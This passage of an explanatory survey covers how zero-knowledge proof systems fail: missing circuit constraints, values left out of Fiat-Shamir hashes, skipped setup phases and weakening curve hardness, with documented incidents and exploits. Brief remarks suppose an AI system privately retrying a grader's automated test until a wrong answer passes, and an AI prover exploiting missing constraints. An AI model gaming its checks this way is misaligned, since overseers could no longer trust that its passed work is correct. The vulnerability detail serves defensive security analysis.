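| Total | | 141 | 124 | 101 |

Circuits accounted for 70 percent of the faults, and 88 percent of all faults broke soundness. Of the other 17 faults, 14 affected completeness and three leaked private information.

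The share of faults found in circuits depends on where the researchers looked. Circuits accounted for 86 of the 101 faults from audits but only three of the 24 from bug trackers. This probably reflects what clients pay auditors to read, so the 70 percent figure is a poor estimate of the share of undiscovered faults that are in circuits. The researchers also caution that many of the reports lacked a working demonstration, so some of the faults may not have been exploitable.

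Incorrect translation of program logic into equations caused 34 of the 99 circuit faults, and missing checks on inputs caused 25. In another 14, the code computed a value that no equation constrained. Nine came from reusing a circuit in a setting it did not suit, and eight from overlooking that numbers wrap around in modular arithmetic. The remaining nine were mostly design errors and ordinary programming mistakes.

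All but four of the circuit faults left the circuit under-constrained, and only one made it over-constrained, so that it rejected correct results. This may be partly because over-constrained circuits inconvenience honest users, so developers notice and fix the fault before an audit.

The study also compared ten published tools and languages. Nearly all targeted under-constrained circuits, and none covered the integration layer. Some tools search code for known patterns, which is fast but finds only the patterns their designers thought of. Others use automated solvers to look for a second solution to the equations, and these struggle with modular arithmetic in large circuits. Auditors had used specialised tools in only five of the 75 reports. The study also discusses requiring agreement from a second proof system, which reduces the risk of accepting a false result but can halt the system when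 the two disagree.

### What newer surveys have added

Kolozyan, Sorger and colleagues (2026) ran six of the tools on 70 real faults in Circom circuits for *SoK*, a later survey that shares an author with the 2024 study. When the researchers isolated the faulty code, the tools together detected 32 of the 70 faults, or 46 percent. On the 56 original projects that still compiled, they detected 11 faults, or 20 percent. Many runs on full projects ended in errors or timeouts.

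The tools did best on the simplest mistakes. In isolated code, they detected all six cases where a value had no equation but none of the six design errors. The researchers did not measure false alarms, though they noticed that two of the tools produced many.

Most of the tools look for circuits that allow two different outputs for the same input. A circuit that allows only one output passes this test even if that output is wrong. For example, a division circuit would pass if it accepted only 2 remainder 3 for 7 divided by 2. To detect the error, a tool needs a specification of division, which somebody has to write. The 48 practitioners who answered the researchers' survey considered under-constrained circuits the best-covered type of fault and named errors of meaning as a major gap.

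Formal verification goes further by using a mathematical proof to show that every solution to the equations is an execution the processor's specification allows. Kolozyan and colleagues found that most such work on zkVMs covers individual components. The proofs for OpenVM, for instance, assume that the mechanism connecting the parts of the circuit is sound. A valid proof can also be useless if its theorem is misstated, and mathematical proofs written by AI carry the same risk.

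### RISC Zero, Polygon zkEVM and zkSync Era

Three cases from widely used systems show what such omissions can expose. In all three, researchers reported the fault before any known loss.

RISC Zero develops a zkVM for RISC-V programs. In June 2025 it disclosed a missing constraint that affected every instruction with two input registers and one output register, including division. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-52484* (2025), a malicious prover could make the machine treat both input registers as holding the same value. A division of two different numbers could then pass as a number divided by itself. The fault affected applications that used versions 2.0.0 to 2.0.2. Christoph Hochrainer found it and reported it through a bug bounty programme. RISC Zero rated it "Critical", paid a bounty and corrected the circuit. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-26449 · Risc Zero · Risc0-Zkvm* (2025) adds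 that the affected blockchain verifiers were no longer active and lists no reported exploitation.

Positive Technologies' database nevertheless scores the fault at 2.7 out of 10, or "Low". The score assumes slight damage to the zkVM and none to other systems. This is misleading for a proof system, because the worst damage would occur in other systems, such as a contract that releases money when it receives a valid proof.

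Polygon zkEVM, a rollup for Ethereum programs, had almost the same fault as the toy division circuit. The security firm Spearbit found it, according to an auditing tutorial by Zokyo. The circuit did check the size of the remainder, but it compared the remainder with the dividend instead of the divisor. A prover could therefore claim that 101 divided by 10 was 9 remainder 11, since 11 is less than 101. The fix was to compare the remainder with the divisor. Division is a basic operation in Ethereum programs, so the fault could have let a prover falsify the rollup's record of balances. Zokyo doesn't give a date or estimate the money at risk, and it mentions no loss.

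zkSync Era, another Ethereum rollup, had a circuit fault that allowed a malicious prover to alter transactions in a block and still obtain a valid proof. The security firm ChainLight discovered it on September 15, 2023, and reported it four days later, according to ChainCatcher's *The security agency ChainLight received a $50,000 bounty from Matter Labs* (2023). Halborn had finished an audit of zkSync Era circuits and the verifier that March. Matter Labs, the rollup's developer, fixed the fault and paid ChainLight 50,000 USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar.

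Blockworks' *ChainLight saved zkSync Era from $1.9B exploit* reports that an attacker could have taken 100,000 ether. The $1.9 billion in its headline would require a price of $19,000 per ether, about ten times what it was at the time, so the true figure was closer to $190 million. The attacker would also have needed access to Matter Labs' internal systems or its signing key, and a 21-hour delay on withdrawals would have given the company time to react.

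Polygon had a similar safeguard. Verichains' *Discovering and Fixing a Critical Vulnerability in Polygon zkEVM*, which concerns a different fault, describes exploitation as unlikely because only a component operated by Polygon's team could have carried it out. Restricting who can submit proofs protected users in both systems, but users had to rely on the prover's honesty, which a proof should make unnecessary.

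### Forged proofs in use

A proof based on a false trace passes the same checks as a proof based on a correct one, and it does not show the omission that made it possible. Somebody can rerun the program and notice that the result is wrong if the inputs are public, but outsiders cannot do this when the inputs are private.

The Orchard pool of the cryptocurrency Zcash, which conceals the amounts and owners of coins, had an under-constrained circuit from its launch in May 2022 until June 1, 2026. Wilcox, McGee and Hornby explain in *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* that anyone who knew of the fault could have created unlimited counterfeit coins. Hornby, a security researcher, had found it on May 29 with the help of Anthropic's Opus 4.8, released the day before. Cryptography alone cannot establish whether someone else had used the fault earlier. Wilcox, McGee and Hornby think this is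 unlikely, partly because many leading cryptographers had examined the system for years without noticing the fault. The uncertainty was still costly, and BlockSec (2026) reports that Zcash's currency lost over 40 percent of its value after the disclosure.

Zcash's developers can still count the coins that leave the pool. If more come out than ever went in, some must be counterfeit. Chaliasos and colleagues had pointed out two years earlier that this test does not detect a forger as long as total withdrawals do not exceed total deposits.

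Orchard also suggests, though this is an inference, that a verifier relying on human reviewers having found no missing constraints should expect less protection against an AI prover that is better than they are at finding them. False traces that satisfy an under-constrained circuit's equations already exist, and the prover only has to find one, so the remaining protection depends on the prover's ability, unlike the sum-check bound.

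In 2024 Chaliasos and colleagues knew of no publicly disclosed malicious attack on a system that used succinct proofs. Two thefts followed in June 2026, both from contracts that Aztec had retired. On June 14 an attacker took about $2.28 million from Aztec Connect. Its circuit counted transactions correctly but, according to BlockSec, did not include the count in the proof's public values. The contract took the count from unverified data instead, so the proof and the payout could cover different lists of transactions.

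Rekt's *Aztec Bridge* reports that the circuit exploited in the June 17 theft used a summary of the system's records in two places but lacked an equation requiring the two copies to match. This let the attacker prove ownership of funds that did not exist and take about $2.2 million. A researcher noticed the withdrawal about three hours later, but the transaction had gone through normally, and it took until the next morning to establish that the proof did not represent real ownership. Aztec's developers had removed the faulty circuit from their code years before, but the verifier on the blockchain still accepted proofs made with it, and nobody could change the contract.

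## Random challenges and setup keys

Even a circuit with no missing equations gives no protection if the prover can predict the random numbers the verifier will use to test the trace. Cryptographers call these numbers challenges, and most deployed systems generate them with a hash function. Some systems also depend on a setup, in which people generate public keys from secret numbers and then destroy the secrets. A mistake in the challenges or the setup can make false proofs pass.

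### Why the prover must commit first

In the earlier sum-check example, the prover falsely claimed a sum of 11. The verifier then randomly chose x = 10, where the prover's line gave 34 instead of the true value, 24. If the prover had known that x would be 10, it could have sent the line 53x + 76. Modulo 97, this line equals 76 at x = 0 and 32 at x = 1, which add up to 11, and it equals the true value, 24, at x = 10. The prover could then have answered every remaining question honestly and passed. A suitable line exists for 96 of the 97 values the verifier might pick.

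The prover has to commit to each message before it learns the next challenge. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025) compares this to a student who locks 100 homework answers in separate boxes before a professor draws ten numbers from a hat. The student can't change the answers afterwards, so the ten the professor grades are a fair sample.

### Replacing the verifier with a hash function

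People watching the draw might suspect that the student had bribed the professor to pick certain numbers. Blockchains have the same problem, because thousands of nodes must accept one proof and none can question the prover live, whereas a person can question an AI system. In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed calculating the challenges from the prover's own messages. A hash function turns data of any length into a short, random-looking number, and changing a single digit produces an unrelated number. The prover hashes its commitment to get the first challenge, answers it, hashes everything so far to get the next one, and continues until the proof is complete. Anyone can repeat the hashing later to check the challenges.

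When a hash function generates challenges from the prover's messages, the prover can privately try different messages until it gets a convenient challenge. Twenty rounds of Freivalds' check miss a wrong matrix about once in a million attempts. A live verifier would catch nearly every attempt and could stop dealing with the prover. If the random vectors come from a hash, however, the prover can test about a million different wrong matrices and submit one that passes. Hash-based challenges therefore require a far smaller chance of error. For the sum-check with 128-bit numbers, the chance was below one in 10³⁶, and a prover making a trillion attempts a second would need more than 30 quadrillion years to make 10³⁶ attempts.

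The same presumably applies to an AI system that can run a copy of the automated test used to judge its work. If the test wrongly passes one bad answer in a million, a system that can privately try several million will probably find one that passes.

### What the hash has to cover

The hash must cover every public value in the statement and every public value the prover produces during the proof, according to Trail of Bits' *Coordinated disclosure of vulnerabilities affecting Girault, Bulletproofs, and PlonK* (2022). Suppose a developer adapts Freivalds' check and derives the random vector from a hash of A and B that leaves out C, the claimed product. The prover can then calculate the vector first and choose a false C that passes. In general, once the prover knows the challenge, it may be able to solve the verifier's equations for a value missing from the hash. Using larger numbers does not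 help, because the prover no longer has to guess.

Trail of Bits, a security firm, named this fault Frozen Heart and found it in seven open-source libraries, including ones from ING Bank and the Ethereum company ConsenSys. It notified the developers on March 18, 2022. By April 12, four had fixed their code and ING had deleted its library, but Trail of Bits could not reach the other two.

Some of the developers had followed the published instructions. The paper that introduced Bulletproofs, a widely used proof system, recommended an insecure calculation, and the mistake went uncorrected for more than four years. Trail of Bits' *A mistake in the bulletproofs paper could have led to the theft* (2023) reports the same fault in Incognito Chain, a privacy-focused blockchain, where an attacker could have created tokens and taken users' funds undetected. The paper on another system, PlonK, did not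 define exactly what was in the "transcript" to be hashed, and several teams left something out. Dao, Miller and colleagues (2023) surveyed open-source code and found 36 weak implementations affecting 12 proof systems.

### Solana and six more systems

Solana, a large blockchain, has a feature called confidential transfers that hides the amounts people send. A built-in program checks proofs that the hidden amounts are valid. On April 16, 2025, a researcher reported that the program left some values out of its hash, according to the Solana Foundation's *Post Mortem*. An attacker could have created unlimited tokens or withdrawn them from any account. While distributing a patch, engineers found a similar fault elsewhere in the code that needed a second patch. Three security firms reviewed the patches, and most of the network had installed them by April 18.

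Less than two months later, on June 10, a researcher from zkSecurity reported another missing value, according to the Solana Foundation's *Post Mortem* (2025). In the type of proof affected, the prover chooses part of the challenge, and zkSecurity explains that the program had failed to hash that part. This time Solana's engineers disabled confidential transfers the next day and the whole proof program on June 19. The Foundation knew of no exploit of either fault, and hardly anyone was using the feature. Confidential transfers returned on June 17, 2026, after an audit contest with a $203,500 prize pool, according to Solana Compass' *Confidential Transfers Return to Solana Mainnet After Year-Long Security Pause*.

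In March 2026 the security firm OtterSec described the same kind of fault in six proof systems from different developers. OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) gives these details:

| System | Missing from the hash | Reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jolt | Intermediate results supplied by the prover | September 2025 | October 3, 2025 |
| Nexus | Intermediate results supplied by the prover | October 2025 | October 24, 2025 |
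| Cairo-M | Public inputs and outputs | October 2025 | October 31, 2025 |
| Ceno | Intermediate results supplied by the prover | November 2025 | March 5, 2026 |
| Expander | Public inputs | November 2025 | January 21, 2026 |
| Binius64 | Public inputs and outputs | December 2025 | December 29, 2025 |

OtterSec also set a public challenge to make vulnerable versions of Jolt and Nexus accept a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians proved in the 1990s. Rekt's *Default Settings* reports that most of the six systems protected no money at the time and that nobody lost funds. Each fix took one or two lines of code.

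Ethereum plans to check proofs from several zkVMs for each block. If the zkVMs shared a fault of this kind, a forger could produce a false proof for each zkVM, so the plan would give less protection than it seems to.

### Why developers keep making the same mistake

OtterSec blames the academic literature first. Papers usually describe an interactive protocol, in which the prover can't change a message after receiving the verifier's reply. Developers then have to work out what to hash. Modern systems are also split into modules, and each module's developers may assume that another module hashes a particular value. Hashing also takes computation, which tempts developers to leave out values that seem harmless.

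Proof systems for AI depend on the same step. *zkComposer* (2026), on proofs that an AI model ran correctly, notes that each challenge must depend on all the prover's earlier messages, so the prover must work through the model's layers one at a time, in order. *VRMaaS* (2026) describes a prototype for proving the scores a reward model gives AI outputs during training. The prototype's hash covers the request, the model's weights and the service's configuration, as well as the prover's messages.

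Testing with an honest prover does not normally reveal the omission, just as it does not reveal a missing equation in a circuit. But publishing sample proofs with the correct challenges offers a simple remedy that circuits lack, because an implementation that leaves out a value will calculate different challenges and fail the test. Trail of Bits thought such samples could more or less eliminate the fault, but doubted that anyone would produce them for every system.

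Software can also hash every message automatically as the prover sends it. Binius64 did this, but its public inputs and outputs reached the verifier separately, so they were not hashed. A standard might help with such cases. *Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (Orrù, 2026) specifies how to turn the prover's messages into input for the hash function, but it was still a draft in August 2026.

### When the transform fails without a coding error

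David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern proved in 1996 that the Fiat–Shamir transform is secure if the hash function behaves like an ideal source of randomness. Real hash functions are fixed programs, and in the early 2000s researchers built protocols that were secure with a live verifier but insecure with any real hash function. Because the researchers had designed these protocols to fail, many programmers assumed that ordinary protocols were safe.

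In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed that an ordinary protocol was not secure when a hash function generated its challenges. They studied GKR, which Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum published in 2008 and which uses sum-check to verify a circuit layer by layer. A hash function is a program, so another program can contain a copy of it. They designed a program that uses such a copy to calculate the challenges in advance and arranges its intermediate values to pass the checks at exactly those points. Switching to another hash function does not help, because an attacker can write a similar program for any of them.

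A useful program can also contain such a program. In Quanta's example, a homework-grading program gives every assignment the right grade, but a student with wrong answers can still produce a valid proof that the program passed those answers.

The company Polyhedra, which sold a version of the system as Expander, quickly adopted a change that the researchers had suggested. Arnon and Yogev (2025) proposed another in *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation*. Both changes require the program being proved to be simpler than the hash function, so that the program cannot contain a copy of it. Some applications cannot meet this requirement, and Rothblum warned that another attack might get around the requirement.

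Experts disagree about the practical danger, mostly over whether an attacker could get a malicious program into use. Schneier (2025), in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, calls the result exciting in theory but the situation "highly contrived", and expects no real-world break. Yogev believed an attacker could easily use the result to steal money. Ran Canetti of Boston University pointed out that programmers often modify code for different operating systems, which could give an attacker a chance to hide something in it. Thaler thought people were unlikely to choose a malicious program over a more efficient one, and worried more about ordinary coding errors.

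Expander's history supports Thaler's priorities. Polyhedra patched it against the new attack in early 2025, but in November OtterSec reported that Expander was leaving public inputs out of the hash.

Fenzi (2026), in *How to prove more false statements*, extends the theoretical attack to systems that automatically convert a program into equations, including variants of two well-known protocols, Spartan and Aurora. The attacker still has to control the program. Fenzi also proves that this extension fails if the system makes a simple change and calculates the first challenge from the finished equations instead of the program that generated them.

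These attacks require the prover to choose the program, so a company that writes its own program and asks an untrusted server to run it is at little risk. By inference, an AI system that both writes a program and proves that it ran correctly would meet that requirement. Its proof would then be weaker evidence unless the developers had used one of the protections.

Formal verification does not yet settle the matter. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) proves that a version of GKR is sound when a live verifier picks the challenges at random, but the running software uses the Fiat–Shamir transform, which the proof does not cover. Chiesa and Orrù (2025) found a similar gap in the theory of Fiat–Shamir itself. Theorists usually assume that a hash function's inputs and outputs can be as large as needed, but real hash functions have fixed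 sizes, so practitioners use different variants of the transform. Chiesa and Orrù analysed a variant closer to those in use.

### What a trusted setup produces

Groth16, the system with very small proofs, chooses a random test point during setup, so the verifier doesn't need to ask questions during the proof. The setup hides this point in two public keys, one for making proofs and one for checking them. The prover and verifier can calculate with the hidden numbers without learning them, as long as the underlying elliptic-curve problem stays hard. Anyone who learns these numbers can forge proofs, like the sum-check prover who knew that x would be 10.

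Developers create the secrets in a ceremony with many participants so that nobody has to trust one person with them. Suppose the secret is a product modulo 97 and three participants contribute 5, 12 and 31. Each multiplies the hidden number by their own contribution without seeing the result. The secret is 17, but if the first two participants share their contributions with each other, they learn only that it is 60 times an unknown number, modulo 97, so it could be anything from 1 to 96. zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* explains that one honest participant who destroys their contribution is enough to keep the secret safe, even if all the others are dishonest.

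The Groth16 ceremony has two phases. The first produces numbers that developers can reuse for many circuits, and the second produces the keys for one circuit. Each phase needs at least one honest participant. The participants also need correct instructions, because a ceremony cannot protect against a mistake in the procedure for generating the keys.

### Zcash's counterfeiting flaw

Zcash had such a mistake years before the Orchard fault came to light. *The infinite inflation glitch* recounts that Zcash held a ceremony for an earlier proof system, BCTV14. The published method for generating BCTV14 keys produced extra values that should not have been public. According to OSV's *CVE-2019-7167* (2019), a cheating prover could use these values to get around one of the verifier's checks and turn a valid proof of one statement into an apparently valid proof of another. An attacker could have created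 unlimited counterfeit coins, even if every participant in the ceremony had been honest.

Ariel Gabizon, an engineer at the company behind Zcash, noticed the mistake on March 1, 2018, while preparing a conference talk. Zcash was worth more than $1 billion at the time (Hackett, 2019, *Zcash Discloses Vulnerability That Could Have Allowed ‘Infinite Counterfeit’ Cryptocurrency*). Four people kept it secret until October 28, when they fixed it in a scheduled upgrade by moving to a different proof system. They warned two other affected projects on November 13 and told the public on February 5, 2019. At least one smaller cryptocurrency, Bitcoin Private, received no private warning and was apparently still vulnerable that day.

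*On the security of the BCTV Pinocchio zk-SNARK variant* (Gabizon, 2019) proves that the system is secure without the extra values if the circuit meets a technical condition. Publication and expert attention had not exposed the error. *A Note on the Unsoundness of vnTinyRAM's SNARK* (Parno, 2015) had reported a soundness problem in the same family of systems three years before Gabizon noticed this one.

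The company saw no sign of counterfeiting but could not rule it out. Its chief executive, Zooko Wilcox, argued that very few people understood the cryptography well enough to have found and used the flaw. As with Orchard, this argument gets weaker as AI systems gain that expertise.

### Veil Cash and FoomCash

In February 2026 two small projects lost money because nobody had run the second phase of their Groth16 setup. The setup software fills the key with placeholder values until the first participant contributes, and both projects had deployed verifiers that still contained the placeholders. These verifiers accepted forged proofs as well as honest users' proofs.

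Veil Cash let users deposit money and withdraw it later without revealing which deposit was theirs. Around February 20, someone withdrew 2.9 ether, about $5,000, without having deposited anything. The security firm Decurity rescued another 2.025 ether from the project's remaining pools, and later the same day whoever had taken the 2.9 ether returned it. An auditor had examined Veil Cash, but the audit did not cover the verifier.

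FoomCash, a lottery, had a much larger balance. On February 26, after descriptions of the Veil Cash fault had appeared online, two parties used the same method to take $2.26 million from it, according to Rekt's anonymously written *The Unfinished Proof*. Estimates from the first few days were lower, between $1.4 million and $1.8 million. Decurity emptied the contract on Ethereum before a thief could, returned $1.84 million within hours and received a $100,000 fee. A researcher known as duha took about $320,000 from the contract on Base, another blockchain, and kept it as a bounty after a public dispute with FoomCash. The incident therefore cost FoomCash about $420,000.

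The researcher worked for zkSecurity, which described these in its article as the first known exploits of live circuits of this kind. They came four months before the thefts from Aztec's retired contracts. FoomCash had publicly offered the money on Base, then worth about $500,000, to anyone who could take it, an offer open since June 27, 2025. Nobody claimed it for eight months, although the fault was visible in a public key. An unclaimed bounty is therefore weak evidence that a system is secure.

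A skipped setup phase can be detected from the keys. After the FoomCash incident, the security firm Dedaub searched many blockchains for keys with the same fault and found no other relevant contract with significant money or recent activity. Such a search cannot reveal whether participants in a completed ceremony kept their secrets instead of deleting them, because the keys look the same either way.

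## Hardness assumptions and provers able to break them

A prover that can solve the mathematical problem protecting a system's keys or commitments can get the system to accept false proofs, even if the circuit is complete, the challenges are hashed correctly and the setup was honest. Freivalds' check and sum-check with a live verifier don't depend on such a problem, but most deployed systems do because they need short proofs that fit in one message.

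| Type of proof | Examples | What the prover must be unable to do |
|---|---|---|
| Pairing-based | Groth16, PlonK | Recover numbers hidden on an elliptic curve |
| Curve-based without pairings | Bulletproofs | The same, on other curves |
| Hash-based | RISC Zero, SP1 | Find two inputs with the same hash |
| Lattice-based | Jolt's 2026 version | Find short solutions to certain large systems of equations |

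Many hash-based systems also rely on conjectures about error-correcting codes to keep their proofs small. In the 14 months to December 2026, mathematicians disproved the strongest of these conjectures, and the US government warned that AI companies had found weaknesses in deployed cryptography.

### Hidden numbers and bits of security

In the earlier setup example, three participants created the secret 17. To let others calculate with it, they could publish 5¹⁷ modulo 97, which is 83. Computing 83 from 17 takes five multiplications. Recovering 17 from 83 requires finding which power of 5 gives 83, which is called the discrete logarithm problem. Modulo 97 there are only 96 powers to try, but real systems hide their secrets on elliptic curves with about 2²⁵⁶ possibilities. On some curves, an operation called a pairing also lets the verifier check the product of two hidden numbers. Groth16 uses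 pairings to check all of a circuit's multiplications with very little data.

Cryptographers measure the difficulty of an attack in bits. Cook (2026), in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, explains that x bits of security means an attack takes as much computation as breaking the standard cipher AES with an x-bit key. Each extra bit doubles the attacker's work.

The best established general method for breaking an N-bit curve takes about 2^(N/2) steps, far fewer than trying every possibility, so a 256-bit curve has 128 bits of security. ECDLP LIVE's *Hall of Fame*, a list of curve-breaking challenges, lists a 131-bit curve from a 1997 contest as unsolved and puts the work to break it at 2⁶⁵ steps. P-256, a standard curve used across the internet, would take about nine quintillion times as many steps.

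### BN254 before the warnings

Ethereum's cheapest way to check a proof uses a curve called BN254. EVM Threat Models' *Precompile Summary* describes the BN254 pairing check as the fundamental operation for verifying Groth16 proofs on the blockchain. BN254 would have 127 bits of security against the general method of attack, but pairings also let an attacker carry hidden numbers from the curve into a different number system, where better algorithms exist. Zellic's *BN254 security level* reports that improvements in those algorithms had lowered the estimate to about 102 bits, and that Zcash moved to another curve, BLS12-381, for this reason.

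The drop from 127 to 102 bits makes an attack about 33 million times easier, yet BN254 remained the usual choice. *Why BN254, and when to switch off it*, a developer's blog post, gives two reasons. Ethereum had built-in support for BN254, and changing that would require upgrading the whole network. A pairing on BLS12-381 also takes roughly 50 percent longer, and the curve's data takes up 50 percent more space.

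A hash-based zkVM may still depend on the BN254 curve. Several of these systems convert their final proof into a Groth16 proof over that curve to make it cheaper to check on Ethereum, so a forger only has to attack that last step.

### A faster algorithm, without a known running time

In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic independently published work claiming to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how much time certain logic puzzles require. Other researchers are still checking these results. Assuming they hold, researchers in Bochum, including Akshima and Eike Kiltz, derived a new algorithm for elliptic-curve discrete logarithms. According to kjfriedo's *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, it takes an expected 2^O(b/(log b)^¼) steps on a curve, such as P-256 or BN254, over a b-bit prime field. A team from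 Zhejiang University followed with a version that does not use randomness.

The algorithm is subexponential, so for large enough curves it is faster than any method whose exponent grows in proportion to b. Whether it is faster at practical sizes depends on the constant hidden by the O notation. The table shows the exponent for a 256-bit curve, using the base-2 logarithm and ignoring smaller terms.

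| Hidden constant | Steps for the new algorithm | Steps for the old method |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2³⁰⁴ | 2¹²⁸ |
| 1 | 2¹⁵² | 2¹²⁸ |
| 0.5 | 2⁷⁶ | 2¹²⁸ |

The new algorithm would be slower than the old one on every curve smaller than 65,536 bits if its constant were 1, but it would seriously threaten every 256-bit curve if the constant were 0.5. Neither team gave a figure for P-256, and kjfriedo notes that nobody had publicly recovered a private key.

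Diem's *An interesting result without any cryptological implications* had earlier presented a subexponential method for curves over special number systems. The title was fair because deployed systems did not use such curves. The Bochum result is harder to dismiss because it covers prime fields in general, but it is still an asymptotic result, not an attack on a particular curve.

### The warnings of December 2026

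On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects US classified systems, urged operators of those systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) quotes the main passages. The agency wrote that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". It told operators to inventory their algorithms and look for any it had not approved. Its examples of unapproved algorithms included pairing-based cryptography and all elliptic curves for key exchange and ordinary signatures except P-384 and P-521.

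In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other federal offices said that the advances did "not present an immediate and widespread threat". Eight companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Apple, endorsed the faster transition, according to *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026). None of the official statements named a broken algorithm or specified the resources an attack would need.

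Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography library of the Go programming language, concluded that 256-bit curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". The NSA had excluded them but still allowed P-384 and RSA, an older method, as temporary substitutes. He also argued that the attack must run on ordinary computers, since a new quantum algorithm would not be a significant threat without progress in quantum hardware, and the agency had not mentioned any such progress. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, replied that the agency had already specified P-384 and RSA in earlier guidance, so the same list would have appeared even without a new attack.

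The Ethereum Foundation was more specific on December 6, when it called BN254 insecure and told users of Tornado Cash, a service that hides where payments come from, to withdraw their money (Halvorsen, 2026, *Buterin*). The Foundation said today's computers could attack the system, but that the Ethereum blockchain and ordinary wallets were safe (Abrams, 2026, *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*). A day later, Maldonado (2026, *Buterin duda de la criptografía de validadores de Ethereum*) reported that Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin had extended the concern to BLS12-381, which validators use to sign their votes. Buterin said work on replacing it with hash-based methods had sped up, but gave no date.

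The Foundation's statement, which appeared after Hurst wrote, supports Valsorda's reading more than Hurst's. The statement does not settle what happened to P-256, because BN254 had a weakness of its own.

### Which attacks are public

*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) separates two sets of findings that many people had confused. On November 30 Anthropic published research on lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. Outside cryptographers judged it interesting but no threat to cryptography in use. According to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), Anthropic agreed that there was no practical break but said it was "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run. NIST, the US standards agency, examined the results and said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards (NIST, 2026).

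The other findings, which AI companies disclosed privately to the government, were still secret on December 7. Soghoian writes that, as he understands it, the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy. He also cites a Reuters report that the NSA had shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography and proposed a "first look" at the results of any work that continued. Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him that P-256 was broken, but added that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people.

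Cook explains the difference. To cryptographers, a system is broken if it offers less security than they had believed, even if an attack is still very expensive. He repeats a rumour that a new algorithm needs about 2^(N/3) steps instead of 2^(N/2). EconoTimes' *StarkWare CEO Warns Potential Algorithm Could Threaten 256-Bit Elliptic-Curve Systems* (2026) attributes a similar estimate to Eli Ben-Sasson, whose company develops hash-based proofs and would gain from a move away from curves. Nobody has published such an algorithm. If it exists, and if its cost depends on the number of possible secrets as the old method's does, it would have these effects:

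| Curve | Size of the secret | Old general method | Rumoured method |
|---|---|---|---|
| BN254 | 254 bits | 127 bits (102 through the pairing) | 85 bits |
| BLS12-381 | 255 bits | about 127 bits | 85 bits |
| P-256 | 256 bits | 128 bits | 85 bits |
| P-384 | 384 bits | 192 bits | 128 bits |

Valsorda warns readers not to be misled by the number in BLS12-381, which refers to the curve's coordinates. Replacing BN254 with BLS12-381, the upgrade that Zcash made and other developers planned, would therefore give almost no protection against this attack.

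Cook estimates that the energy needed to break 85-bit security would cost around $100 million, plausibly between $10 million and $1 billion. At the same rate, breaking 102-bit security would cost about $13 trillion, so the published weakness in BN254 does not explain the Foundation's warning. Either the Foundation was being very cautious or it knew of a better attack than the published ones.

### Why one broken key can expose a whole system

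The blockchain researcher Justin Drake, whom Cook quotes, advised people with less than $10 million in assets that they did not need to act. This advice makes sense for wallets, because an attacker has to break each wallet's key separately, but not for proof systems. Everyone who uses a Groth16 circuit relies on the same setup key, and an attacker who recovers the secrets behind it can forge any number of proofs. The cost of the attack should therefore be compared with all the money the circuit protects, not with one user's balance. Even an honest setup ceremony doesn't prevent this, because the attacker calculates the secrets that the participants destroyed.

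Contracts that nobody can change will keep accepting forged proofs, as Aztec's did. But if a verifier accepted a proof before anyone could break the curve, a later attack does not make the result false. Encrypted messages lack this advantage, because someone can record one today and decrypt it years later.

### Hash-based proofs and error-correcting codes

Hash-based proofs have no hidden setup secrets for an attacker to recover. To change its trace after committing to it, the prover would have to find two inputs with the same hash. With a 256-bit hash, a generic collision search takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts. Attacks on elliptic curves do not apply because they use the algebra of the curve.

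Designers have made further assumptions for the sake of efficiency. A zkVM that verifies one proof inside another has to express the hash function as equations, and conventional hash functions need many. Developers therefore often use newer functions such as Poseidon, which consist mainly of additions and multiplications modulo a prime. Cryptographers have had less time to attack these functions, and in November 2024 the Ethereum Foundation started a research programme to test Poseidon.

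The other assumption concerns the encoding. The prover encodes its trace as a longer string, and the verifier reads a few random positions to test whether the string is close to a valid encoding. To save work, the verifier tests a random combination of many strings instead of each one separately. A proximity gap guarantees that either every combination is close to a valid encoding or almost none is, so combining bad strings is unlikely to hide their errors.

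Suppose the encoding is four times as long as the data. Mathematicians have proved that the guarantee holds for strings that differ from valid encodings in up to about half of their positions. The strongest conjecture extended this to about three quarters. A designer who relies on the conjecture can get the same calculated security from half as many reads:

| Basis | Chance that one read misses the error | Security from 50 reads | Reads for 128 bits |
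|---|---|---|---|
| Proved result | 1/2 | 50 bits | 128 |
| Strongest conjecture | 1/4 | 100 bits | 64 |

In late 2025 researchers disproved the strongest conjecture. Designers could then no longer claim 100 bits of security for a system with 50 reads. The proved result still guarantees 50 bits, but the real security may be higher, and weaker versions of the conjecture remain open. A counterexample also does not give a prover a way to forge a proof. The problem is simpler to fix than a broken hash function because the verifier can read more positions. Each additional read makes the proof larger, so the main benefit of the conjecture had been smaller proofs.

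### The Ethereum Foundation's security targets

On December 18, 2025, the Ethereum Foundation announced that it would give priority to security over speed, according to Brave New Coin's *Ethereum Shifts Focus From Speed to Security With New 2026 Deadline* (2025). It set three deadlines for developers of systems that prove Ethereum blocks, which Particle.news' *Ethereum Sets 2026 Security Roadmap for zkEVMs With Mandatory 128-Bit Standard* describes:

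| Deadline | Provable security | Largest final proof | Other requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of February 2026 | none set | none set | Use soundcalc, the Foundation's security calculator |
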